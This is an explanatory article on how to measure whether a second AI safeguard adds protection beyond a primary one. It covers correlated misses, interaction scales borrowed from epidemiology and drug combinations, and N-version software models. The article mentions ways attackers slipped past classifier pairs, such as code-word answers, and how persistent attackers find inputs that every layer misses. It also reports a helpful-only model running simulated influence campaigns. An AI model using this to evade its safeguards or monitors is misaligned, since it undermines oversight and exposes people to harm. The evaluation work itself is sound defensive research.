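# Measuring whether layered AI safeguards add protection beyond a primary safeguard

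## What it means for a second safeguard to add protection

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on one mechanism to keep a system from helping with something harmful, such as building a weapon or stealing passwords. They train the model to refuse, then add checks on users' requests, the model's answers, and the actions an automated agent is about to take. Each of these mechanisms is a safeguard, or layer, and all of them running together form a stack. Usually one layer, the primary safeguard, is already in place when someone proposes another. The new layer adds protection if it stops harm that the primary safeguard would have let through. Testing the new layer by itself is easy, but the resulting accuracy figure does not show how much of that harm it stops.

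### The common layers, and why developers stack them

Refusal training works inside the model. After a language model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests before release, compares the fully trained model with a "helpful-only" version that had less of this training. The helpful-only version ran simulated social-media influence campaigns and earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

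A request classifier is a separate model that screens what the user sends, and an answer classifier screens what comes back, often while the main model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired the two, partly so that the request classifier could catch attempts to get around the answer classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how attackers later got past such a pair, for instance by having the model answer in code words that look innocent without the question. Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question.

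A probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues put one probe at about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

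Rule filters are cruder. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one that compares each action an AI agent proposes with 174 text patterns before the action runs. In human review, the last of the common layers, a person decides cases that another layer has flagged as doubtful. Evaluators then have to decide whether a flagged case counts as stopped. One of the models that Yang used as a check flagged 47 of 560 harmful actions for review, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether he scored such flags as catches or misses.

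Developers stack these layers because none is reliable enough alone, a practice engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. Yang applies the same calculation to measured rates. If a rule layer misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a model misses 10.5%, the two together should miss about 1.4%.

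Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes two layers of defense against hidden malicious instructions, one on data coming into the model and one on actions going out, and concludes that an attack "has to defeat both independently to succeed". The position of the layers means that an attack must defeat both, but it doesn't establish whether an attack that has beaten the first is more likely than usual to beat the second. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) criticizes the security literature for recommending layered safeguards without having measured, for any pair, whether the two fail on different inputs.

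### Added protection

Call the share of harmful attempts that succeed against the primary safeguard alone the primary-only rate, p1. Added protection is p1 minus the rate with both safeguards running, on the same cases and against the same adversary. Alotaibi and Ahmed give it in a form that shows where it comes from:

added protection = p1 × (1 − Pr[second misses | first misses])

The term in square brackets is the share of the primary safeguard's misses that the second layer also misses. Nothing else about the second layer appears in the formula, so its performance on attempts that the primary safeguard already stops does not affect the result.

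Suppose that 1,000 harmful attempts would all succeed against a system with no safeguards. The primary safeguard misses 100 of them. The second safeguard, used alone on the same 1,000 attempts, misses 200. Of the 1,000, 60 attempts get past both.

| | Second layer stops | Second layer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary stops | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Primary misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

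Suppose 100 of 1,000 attack attempts (10%) get through with the primary safeguard alone, and 60 (6%) get through with both safeguards. The second safeguard's added protection is then 4 percentage points, which is a 40% reduction in successful attacks.

If the two layers missed attempts independently, the second would miss 20% of the primary's misses, the same as its solo miss rate. Only 20 attempts would then get past both layers, and the added protection would be 8 percentage points, an 80% cut in misses. The actual protection is lower than the solo miss rates would lead someone to expect. In the table, the second layer misses 60% of the primary's misses, perhaps because attempts that get past the primary safeguard are hard for any safeguard to catch.

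The same shortfall shows up as a correlation. Write φ for the correlation between the two layers' misses, 0 when they are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the identity

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where p2 is the second layer's own miss rate. With p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.2 and a joint miss rate of 0.06, φ comes out at one third. They attach a warning to it: the identity holds for two layers that check the same input side by side, whereas real stacks often run in sequence, and a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one has to work with.

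Added protection also depends on which layer is primary. With the same data, if the weaker layer is primary, adding the stronger one lowers the miss rate from 20% to 6%, a gain of 14 points. A layer that performs poorly alone can also add more protection than a better one. A filter that misses 700 of the 1,000 attempts but stops 60 of the 100 that the primary safeguard misses adds 6 points, compared with 4 for the second layer in the example.

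Yang used stacks of three language models to check agents' actions, then counted how many of the harmful actions the models missed would be caught by a further layer. Adding rules for cloud services lowered a rule filter's solo miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but behind the three models the improved filter caught exactly the same actions as the old one. A blocklist of 50 patterns, with a solo miss rate of 85.7%, still caught nine actions that the models had missed (a total over four different three-model stacks, so one action can count more than once). These results show that improving a safeguard's solo score may not add any protection to the stack, though they come from fixed collections of actions, with nobody trying to evade the rules.

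### Three claims in one word

"The second layer adds protection" can mean that it helps at all, that it helps as much as it would if the two layers failed independently, or that it is worth having. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer adds protection whenever it blocks anything that the first admits, so correlated misses reduce the benefit but do not eliminate it. Adding any protection at all is a low bar, yet the cloud rules did not meet it on Yang's cases. The second layer in the 1,000-attempt example easily meets it.

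It fails the second test, since it delivers half the gain that independence predicted. This matters to anyone who works out the safety of a stack by multiplying miss rates: they would expect 2% of attempts to get through, and 6% would. (There is also some dispute to be had over whether multiplying is the right standard for "adding up" in the first place.)

Whether the layer is worth running depends not only on miss rates but also on how bad the harm is, how many attempts there are, what the layer costs to run and how many harmless requests it blocks. The running cost can change a lot without a loss of protection. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues cost about 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers before it. They later cut the cost about fortyfold, partly by using a probe to decide which exchanges needed a closer look, and testers found serious vulnerabilities less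 often than before. A layer that falls well short of independence may still be worth running if the 40 attempts it stops were attempts to make a pathogen. If the primary safeguard hardly ever misses, even a perfectly independent layer may add too little to justify its cost.

### Attack success rates

Both rates in the definition of added protection are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful result, and it means little unless we know who judged the results and how many tries the attacker had.

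The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model with written criteria. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two models had produced under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while a human annotator saw little difference between them (4.2% and 5.0%). The judges differed partly because some counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, while others counted only answers that could plausibly do harm. There was only one annotator, so the human figures are more a reference point than the truth. The spread of nearly 6 percentage points between judges is larger than the 4 points of added protection in the example above.

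Using one judge throughout helps but does not cure the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Put the example through a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The true rates of 10% and 6% turn into 13.5% and 10.1%. Added protection shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, and the 40% cut to 25%. That is with the same errors in both arms. If the added layer changes the look of the answers so that the judge's FPR rises to 9% in the second arm, the measured benefit vanishes, though the second layer is stopping just as many attacks. The error can equally run the other way and flatter the new layer.

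The number of tries can change the result even more. If tries are independent, an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time (1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per try and K is the number of tries). Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, using no special attack and a setting that makes its answers more random. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

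A gain measured on a single attempt is weak evidence of how much a safeguard protects against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards lowered the success rate by a considerable 21.5 points, but a patient attacker still had a better than even chance of succeeding.

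### Undefended and primary-only

A study can use either of two baselines. The undefended rate is the attack success rate with none of the safeguards under study in place. The primary-only rate is the attack success rate with only the primary safeguard in place, and it is the most by which any added safeguard can lower attack success.

A safeguard can add much less behind another safeguard than it does on an undefended model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures show. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model and 3% of the time against the same model behind a guard classifier. Querying the undefended model with several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and taking a vote lowered the success rate from 74% to 65%. That is a reduction of 9 points, but behind the guard classifier the same layer could have removed at most 3. This limit depends on the attacker as well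 as the system. When the researchers switched to an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts, the guard let through 19% of attacks, which left more for a second layer to stop.

"Undefended" can also mean different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two releases of the same trained weights. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and computer security, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. In one passage the card describes Mythos as having no safeguards, yet Mythos still refuses many malicious requests because of its training. The helpful-only version differs from both because it lacks refusal training. When a classifier is tested against a helpful-only model, some of the attempts it blocks may be ones that refusal training would have stopped anyway, so anyone claiming added protection has to name the safeguards that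 were running in the comparison arm.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The most direct way to measure the protection a second safeguard adds is to run the same attempts with and without it, though the result applies only to those attempts and that attacker. Running each layer on a fixed set of harmful cases and recording which ones both miss also tests whether the layers fail independently. However, a fixed set doesn't account for how a real attacker can adapt to the new layer.

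Alotaibi and Ahmed insist on keeping such joint counts separate from two other measurements. In the first, testers attack each layer separately with prompts tailored to it, which shows which harmful goals an attacker can achieve despite that layer. In the second, they attack the whole stack, as an attacker would face it in a deployed system. Neither the joint counts nor the separate attacks predict the result of the attack on the whole stack.

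Tests on harmless requests only help determine whether the layer is worth its drawbacks. Trials with people can show whether a safeguard changes what someone manages to do, which grading written answers cannot show. Deployment records involve real users, but they cannot isolate the second layer's contribution unless the developer also recorded what the primary safeguard would have done alone. Pooling several studies can show whether a gain holds across systems and attackers, as long as the pooled figures use the same kind of baseline.

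## How to tell whether two protections add up

There are at least four defensible ways to predict how well two layered safeguards will work together from each one's separate results. They give different predictions, so the same pair can beat one prediction and fall short of another.

### Four predictions for one pair

Suppose that attackers succeed in 40% of attempts against an undefended system (p0), in 20% with the primary safeguard alone (p1) and in 30% with the added safeguard alone (p2). With both running, they succeed in 13%. Each reference point predicts this fourth rate from p0, p1 and p2.

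| Reference point | Predicted rate with both | Here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute reductions | p1 + p2 − p0 | 10% | Does the added safeguard remove as many percentage points behind the primary as it does alone? |
| Product of risk ratios | p1 × p2 / p0 | 15% | Does it remove the same fraction of successful attacks? |
| Additivity on the log-odds scale | odds1 × odds2 / odds0, turned back into a rate | about 14% | Does it cut the odds of success by the same factor? |
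| Stronger layer alone | the smaller of p1 and p2 | 20% | Does the pair do better than its better member? |

The simplest test is to add the two safeguards' separate effects. The primary safeguard alone lowers the undefended rate by 20 percentage points and the added one alone lowers it by 10, so if their effects were additive, together they would lower it by 30 points, to 10%. They lower it by 27, so their combined effect is less than additive.

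A risk ratio is the rate with a safeguard divided by the rate without it. It is 0.5 for the primary safeguard and 0.75 for the added one. Multiplying them gives 0.375, which predicts that the two safeguards together would reduce the rate from 40% to 15%. Pharmacologists call this multiplication rule Bliss independence. They apply it to drugs that kill cells with independent probabilities, so that the surviving fractions multiply. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* gives an example with two drugs that each kill 99% of cancer cells. If the survivors overlap only by chance, 1% of 1% survive both, and the pair kills 99.99%. For safeguards, a successful attack corresponds to a surviving cell. The rate with both safeguards is 13%, lower than the predicted 15%.

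Multiplying the two success rates directly is correct only when every attempt would succeed without safeguards. Here, 60% of attempts fail against the undefended system, and both rates, 20% and 30%, already include those failures, so multiplying them counts the failures twice. The product, 6%, is therefore too low, and it makes a result of 13% look like a serious shortfall.

The odds of an attack are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure: 0.67 at a success rate of 40%, 0.25 at 20% and 0.43 at 30%. The primary safeguard therefore multiplies the odds by 0.375 and the added one by 0.64. Together they give odds of 0.16, or a rate of 13.8%. Analysts often use the log-odds scale because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is built on it. Its predictions also stay between 0 and 100%, whereas adding the reductions can produce a negative rate.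 When successes are rare, odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal. If all the rates in the example were a tenth as large, the log-odds prediction would be 1.49%, and multiplying the risk ratios would give 1.50%.

The last reference point, which pharmacologists call the highest single agent, is the performance of the stronger layer alone. This is a much lower standard, and the pair exceeds it by 7 points. Since the primary safeguard is the stronger layer here, those 7 points are the protection that the second layer adds.

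Three of the four predictions have a plain meaning in terms of overlap. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 400 would succeed without safeguards, and assume that each safeguard simply blocks some of them without affecting the other. The primary stops 200 and the added one stops 100. If they stop entirely different attacks, 100 get through, which is the 10% that the sum predicts. If the added safeguard stops only attacks that the primary also stops, 200 get through, the 20% of the stronger layer alone. Chance overlap leaves 150. In the example 130 get through, so 30 of the added safeguard's 100 stops duplicated the primary's work. (The log-odds prediction has no such interpretation.)

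For safeguards that only block, 10% and 20% are therefore hard limits, apart from sampling error. A rate outside them would mean that one layer changes how well the other works. For example, a filter that strips the disguise from a prompt might help a model trained to refuse harmful requests recognize the one underneath. The pair could then block more than the sum of what each blocks alone.

### Which scale suits a decision

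Epidemiologists have argued about these scales for decades because they often need to know whether two causes of a disease are worse together than apart. They call a departure from the expected combined effect an interaction. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with figures on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk was far above the 1.5% predicted by adding the separate increases, but below the 5.8% predicted by multiplying the risk ratios.

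Such disagreements are unavoidable. For two safeguards, the product's prediction exceeds the sum's by

(p0 − p1) × (p0 − p2) / p0

which in the four-rate example is 20 × 10 / 40, or 5 points. The gap closes only if one of the safeguards does nothing. So whenever both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, and VanderWeele and Knol call the bare finding that an interaction exists on some scale "relatively uninteresting". A claim of synergy between two safeguards needs the same scrutiny: any result between 10% and 15% in the example is synergy by the product and a shortfall by the sum.

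VanderWeele and Knol choose between the scales by asking how the answer would be used. For example, someone with 100 doses of a drug might have to choose between two groups of patients. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but giving the doses to the second group cures five extra people instead of three.

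The same conflict arises with the safeguards in the example. Suppose a developer runs two systems that face the same number of equally dangerous attempts. One has no safeguards and the other has the primary safeguard. The developer can add the new layer to only one of them. The layer cuts successful attacks by 25% on the undefended system and by 35% on the defended one, but it prevents 100 successful attacks per thousand attempts on the undefended system and only 70 on the defended one. If the aim is to prevent harm, the developer should add the layer to the undefended system.

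Most epidemiologists now favor the additive scale for making decisions. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE statement, a set of reporting guidelines for observational research, which in 2007 described a consensus that this scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* makes the same point about disease prevention, where the factors lower risk, as safeguards do.

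In practice, epidemiologists rarely report interaction on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% examined some form of interaction but only one study reported it on that scale. They attribute this largely to software that prints the multiplicative result automatically. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) add historical habit as a reason, since case-control studies were long common in the field and are suited to estimating ratios.

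There is a respectable case for multiplying when the question is about mechanism. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on developmental disorders, accepts the additive scale for public health but prefers the multiplicative one for a process with stages, where early factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act on that group. A stack of safeguards often works in stages too, since an answer classifier sees only what earlier layers let through. The product is then the natural benchmark for whether the second layer does as well on the first layer's misses as it does in general. The percentage-point difference remains the right basis for deciding whether to install it, because harm depends on how many attacks succeed. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, and an evaluator who publishes all four rates lets readers calculate either. (Pooling studies whose baseline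 risks differ raises the choice of scale again.)

The signs of the standard measures can be misleading for safeguards, because epidemiologists designed the measures mainly for exposures that cause harm. The usual additive measure is the rate with both factors, minus each single rate, plus the rate with neither, which comes to +3 points in the four-rate example. Epidemiologists call a positive value "super-additive", but here it means that the success rate of the attempts was 3 points higher than the sum of the separate effects predicted. Another common measure, the synergy index, divides the combined effect by the sum of the separate effects. It gives 27/30, or 0.9, which correctly means 90% of the summed protection, but a shortfall in protection lowers this index while raising the first measure. VanderWeele and Knol advise recoding protective factors before using the index.

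### The correlation between misses

In the previous section's example of 1,000 attempts, the primary safeguard misses 10%, the added one misses 20%, and the pair misses 6%. Two of the reference points fail here because every attempt would succeed without safeguards. Adding the separate reductions of 90 and 80 percentage points predicts a rate of −70%, and the log-odds calculation has no finite starting value because the odds at 100% are infinite. The other two still work. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts 2%, and using the stronger layer alone predicts 10%.

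The miss correlation φ describes where the actual 6% lies. To derive it, score each attempt 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that stops it. The average score for each layer is its miss rate, p1 or p2. Multiplying an attempt's two scores gives 1 only if both layers miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

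covariance = joint miss rate − p1·p2

A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

φ = (joint miss rate − p1·p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Solving for the joint miss rate gives the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use, which adds a correlation term to p1·p2, the rate expected if the two protections miss independently. In the example, φ is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.33.

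A correlation of 0.33 sounds modest, but for these two layers the highest possible value is 0.67. Their joint misses cannot outnumber the misses of the better layer: the primary misses only 100 attempts, so the two cannot share more than 100. If p1 is the smaller miss rate, putting it in place of the joint miss rate gives the cap:

highest possible φ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

φ can reach 1 only if the two layers miss exactly the same attempts, which requires equal miss rates. The miss rates here differ, so the maximum is lower, and the observed φ is half of it. Likewise, 60 attempts get through both layers, halfway between the 20 expected under independence and the 100 under complete overlap.

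The cap on φ can be low enough to mislead. If the primary safeguard misses 1% of attempts and the added one misses 50%, φ cannot exceed 0.10. At that value, the added layer misses every attempt that the primary misses and so adds no protection, but a reader could take a correlation of 0.10 to mean that the layers are almost independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution against comparing φ between pairs with different miss rates without first adjusting for the difference, and Yang reports φ as a fraction of its cap.

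Multiplying two layers' miss rates also underestimates their joint miss rate if their misses are even slightly positively correlated, and the relative error is larger for more accurate layers. Two layers that each miss 30% of attempts would jointly miss 9% if their misses were independent, and a correlation (φ) of 0.1 raises that to 11.1%. If each layer misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.109%, almost eleven times as much.

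φ can also be calculated for the four-rate example, using only the 400 attempts that would succeed without safeguards. The primary safeguard misses 50% of these, the added safeguard misses 75%, and both miss 32.5%, so φ is −0.23. As long as the layers only block attempts, the pair's risk ratio is lower than the product of the individual risk ratios exactly when the layers' misses are negatively correlated.

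### Multiplication-equivalent layers

A developer may prefer to know how many independent layers a stack is worth. Yang defines the number of multiplication-equivalent layers as

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates: their product, raised to the power of one divided by the number of layers. The reasoning is short. If n independent layers each missed a share g of attempts, they would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate that the evaluator observed, and solving for n, gives the formula. Ecologists describe diversity in a similar way, as the number of equally common species that would make a community just as diverse.

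In the 1,000-attempt example, g is √(0.1 × 0.2), or 0.141, and ln(0.06) / ln(0.141) is 1.44. The two safeguards let through as many attempts as 1.44 independent layers that each miss 14.1%. (Yang's pairs of language-model judges came out at a similar level, roughly 1.2 to 1.4.)

One might expect completely overlapping layers to score 1. They do so only if their miss rates are equal. With complete overlap, the joint miss rate equals that of the better layer, which is lower than the geometric mean whenever the rates differ. The floor is therefore

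ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

which comes to 1.18 in the example. Without the floor, a reader might credit the second layer with 0.44 of a layer, although 0.18 of that comes merely from the difference between the two miss rates.

Yang also rescales the count so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. The example pair scores (1.44 − 1.18) / (2 − 1.18), or 0.32. This is lower than the halfway position found earlier because the layer count uses logarithms and so measures proportional changes. Cutting successful attacks from 100 to 60 achieves half the reduction of a cut from 100 to 20 when measured in attacks stopped, but only about a third in proportional terms. The halfway figure is the better measure of harm prevented.

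A count above the actual number of layers indicates that the misses overlap less than they would by chance. The pair in the four-rate example scores 2.29 on the 400 attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a test finds no joint misses, the formula gives no result because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Yang then reports only a lower bound, which he calculates from the highest joint miss rate compatible with the sample.

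The count measures how independent the layers are, so a stack with a high count can still miss many attempts. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attempts score 2 and let 25% through, while two layers that miss the same 1% of attempts score 1 and let only 1% through. Yang chose the geometric mean so that a layer's accuracy would not raise the count, which is sensible as long as people always quote the count with the joint miss rate.

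### A benefit without independence or synergy

A second protection can be well worth having even if its misses are correlated with the first's and neither makes the other work better. For example, combinations of cancer drugs often outperform single drugs in trials. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability without Drug Additivity*, tested the explanation that patients differ in which drug works for them, so a combination gives each patient two chances of receiving one that does. This is simpler than the explanation oncologists have tended to give, which is that the drugs reinforce each other within a tumour.

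In Palmer and Sorger's model, called independent drug action, each patient benefits only from whichever drug works better for them, so the "stronger alone" rule applies to each patient separately. The name is easy to confuse with Bliss independence. In this model, "independent" means that the drugs do not affect each other inside a patient, but patients who respond to one drug may still be more likely to respond to the other.

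In one melanoma trial, 24% of patients responded to the drug ipilimumab and 54% to nivolumab. If the two responses were unrelated, 35% of patients (76% × 46%) would respond to neither drug and 65% would respond to at least one. That is 11 points more than nivolumab alone achieves, without synergy in any patient. The product rule gives exactly the same figure for the whole group. Combining two protections can therefore produce a large gain across a population even if each individual benefits only from the better one, as long as which one is better varies between individuals.

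Palmer and Sorger checked the model against how long patients lived before their disease worsened. The median was 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 on nivolumab and more than 12 on both. They simulated patients by drawing a time for each drug from the trial's records and keeping the longer one. The simulated median was 14 months with uncorrelated responses and about 13 with a correlation of 0.25, which was close to the trial's result.

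Researchers can measure how strongly responses correlate by transplanting patients' tumours into mice, so that the same tumour can receive many drugs. In such experiments, the average correlation was 0.37, and 0.51 for drugs with related targets. In 41 stomach tumours, one drug held off growth for at least three months in 27% of them and another did so in 17%. Choosing the better drug for each tumour would have achieved this in 41%, even though responses to the two drugs had a correlation of 0.28.

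Combining two drugs added much less when patients' responses to them were highly correlated. Responses to dabrafenib and trametinib, two melanoma drugs that act on the same signalling pathway, had a correlation of 0.72 in the mouse data. In patients, the combination extended the median from 8.7 months on the better drug to 9.3 months, about what the model predicted, and regulators approved it.

About a third of the combinations did better than the model predicted. In advanced pancreatic cancer, two drugs that each gave a median of less than 2 months gave 4.2 months together, against a prediction of 2.0. Independent action could add little there because hardly any patients did well on either drug, so synergy is the more likely explanation. Synergy does occur, but it is not needed to explain most of the combinations' results. Doroshow and Simon (2017), in *On the Design of Combination Cancer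 Therapy*, a commentary in the same journal issue, take the data to suggest that synergy in cell cultures rarely carries over to patients.

The argument's weak point is that trials cannot measure the correlation in human patients directly, because researchers don't know how each patient would have responded to each drug alone. Palmer and Sorger mostly used values from the mice, around 0.28. If the true correlations were much higher, the model would predict less benefit, and synergy would have to explain more of the trial results. They consider this unlikely, since patients who stop responding to one drug often still respond to another.

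Layered safeguards work much like these drug combinations. In the 1,000-attempt example, the added layer stops 40 attempts that the primary missed. To do so, it only has to respond to something in those 40 that the primary did not, and it need not improve the primary itself. Plana, Palmer and Sorger call the logic of such drug combinations "bet-hedging", because an individual patient often benefits from only some of the drugs, sometimes just one. Likewise, most layers in a stack may do nothing to stop a particular attack.

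Adding a second protection as a hedge isn't always worthwhile. When Palmer and Sorger simulated all possible pairs of individually active drugs from the mouse experiments, fewer than 5% were likely to beat the best single drug for the tumour type. The promising pairs combined drugs of similar strength with weakly correlated responses, although a weaker drug could still help if it worked on tumours that resisted the stronger one. Unlike drugs, safeguards also face attackers who can deliberately look for the 60 attempts that both layers miss.

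## Why safeguards fail on the same cases: models and early experiments

Two safeguards that share no flaw and don't affect each other can still miss the same attempts, just because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The method could make software very reliable if the versions failed independently.

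### Difficulty alone makes misses coincide

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers who might write a given program. On each input, some share of their programs would give a wrong answer. The model applies to safeguards if we replace these programs with all the safeguard layers of a given kind that a developer might have built. The difficulty of a harmful case, d, is then the share of those layers that would miss it.

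Pick two layers at random, each without regard to the other. On a case of difficulty d, both miss with probability d × d, so their joint miss rate is the average of d² over all cases. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Average difficulty is the miss rate of a typical layer, so its square is the rate at which two layers would both miss a case if they failed independently. The variance of difficulty is how much the actual rate exceeds that prediction. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

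Suppose that a tenth of all cases are hard and each layer misses 91% of them, while it misses only 1% of the rest.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Each layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.81% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.29% |

Each layer misses 10% of cases overall. If their failures were independent, the pair would miss 1%, but it misses about 8.3%. The variance in difficulty across cases (0.0729) accounts for the whole gap. The second layer therefore adds about 1.7 percentage points of protection, rather than the 9 expected under independence.

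Within each row of the table, the layers miss independently: 91% of 91% is 82.81%. The dependence appears only when the rows are combined, because a miss by the first layer makes it more likely that the case is hard. Hard cases are a tenth of the total but 91% of the cases that the first layer misses and the second layer must catch. The φ identity from the previous section gives a correlation of 0.81 between the two layers.

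Adding layers of the same kind reduces misses slowly. Three layers would miss 7.5% of cases, and ten would miss 3.9%. If their failures were independent, ten layers would miss only one case in ten billion.

Failing on the same cases matters even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no version of the program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. On average, a version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in the model it cuts the rate by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion runs takes 17 versions in the model, compared with five if failures were independent.

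The model describes what happens on average over many random choices of layers. A particular pair may do better or worse, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two given versions might happen to fail on entirely different inputs. So the model gives a reason to expect overlap, but an evaluator still has to measure the pair that the developer actually installed. (Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the overlap in AI stacks comes from difficulty.)

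### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both layers come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let programmers use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

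joint miss rate = p1·p2 + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer cases than independence predicts.

In the example, keep each layer's miss rates at 91% on its own hard tenth and 1% elsewhere, and vary how much the two hard tenths overlap:

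| Share of one layer's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 8.29% |
| Half | 4.24% |
| A tenth, as expected by chance | 1.00% |
| None | 0.19% |

Every row has the same two solo miss rates, and the joint miss rate varies more than fortyfold.

Littlewood and Miller argue that methods which force different design decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. They also found the best way to allocate this diversity in a system that works as long as any one of its versions works. A stack behaves the same way when one layer's block is enough. These results are encouraging for anyone who builds stacks, but they show only what is possible, not whether a probe and an answer classifier actually tend to miss different attacks.

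Diversity can also decrease over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends these models to include testing and debugging, which make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Safeguards could plausibly become more alike too if developers keep retraining every layer on the same collection of known attacks.

### Common causes and the beta factor

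Some joint failures have nothing to do with how hard a case is. Two classifiers may run on a server that goes down, or one faulty update may disable both. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other industrial systems call these common-cause failures. A simple way to allow for them is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also takes out its backups. If each of n layers misses a share p of cases, and p is small, then approximately

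joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers misses from the common cause, and the second covers separate misses that coincide by chance. With p at 1% and β at 10%, two layers jointly miss 0.108% of cases, and a third layer reduces this only to 0.100%. Adding more layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below βp, because the common cause makes every layer fail.

The beta factor adds only one number to the model, but it can mislead when layers fail together because some cases are harder than others. In the example with hard and easy cases, a β of about 0.83 would reproduce the 8.3% joint miss rate for two layers. The same β would predict that ten layers also miss 8.3%, but they would actually miss 3.9%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failure varies from input to input.

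The two explanations also require different fixes. Moving one classifier to another server removes a common cause of failure, but it doesn't help with attacks that are hard for both classifiers to detect.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The models did not show whether real programs fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs shared.

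Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

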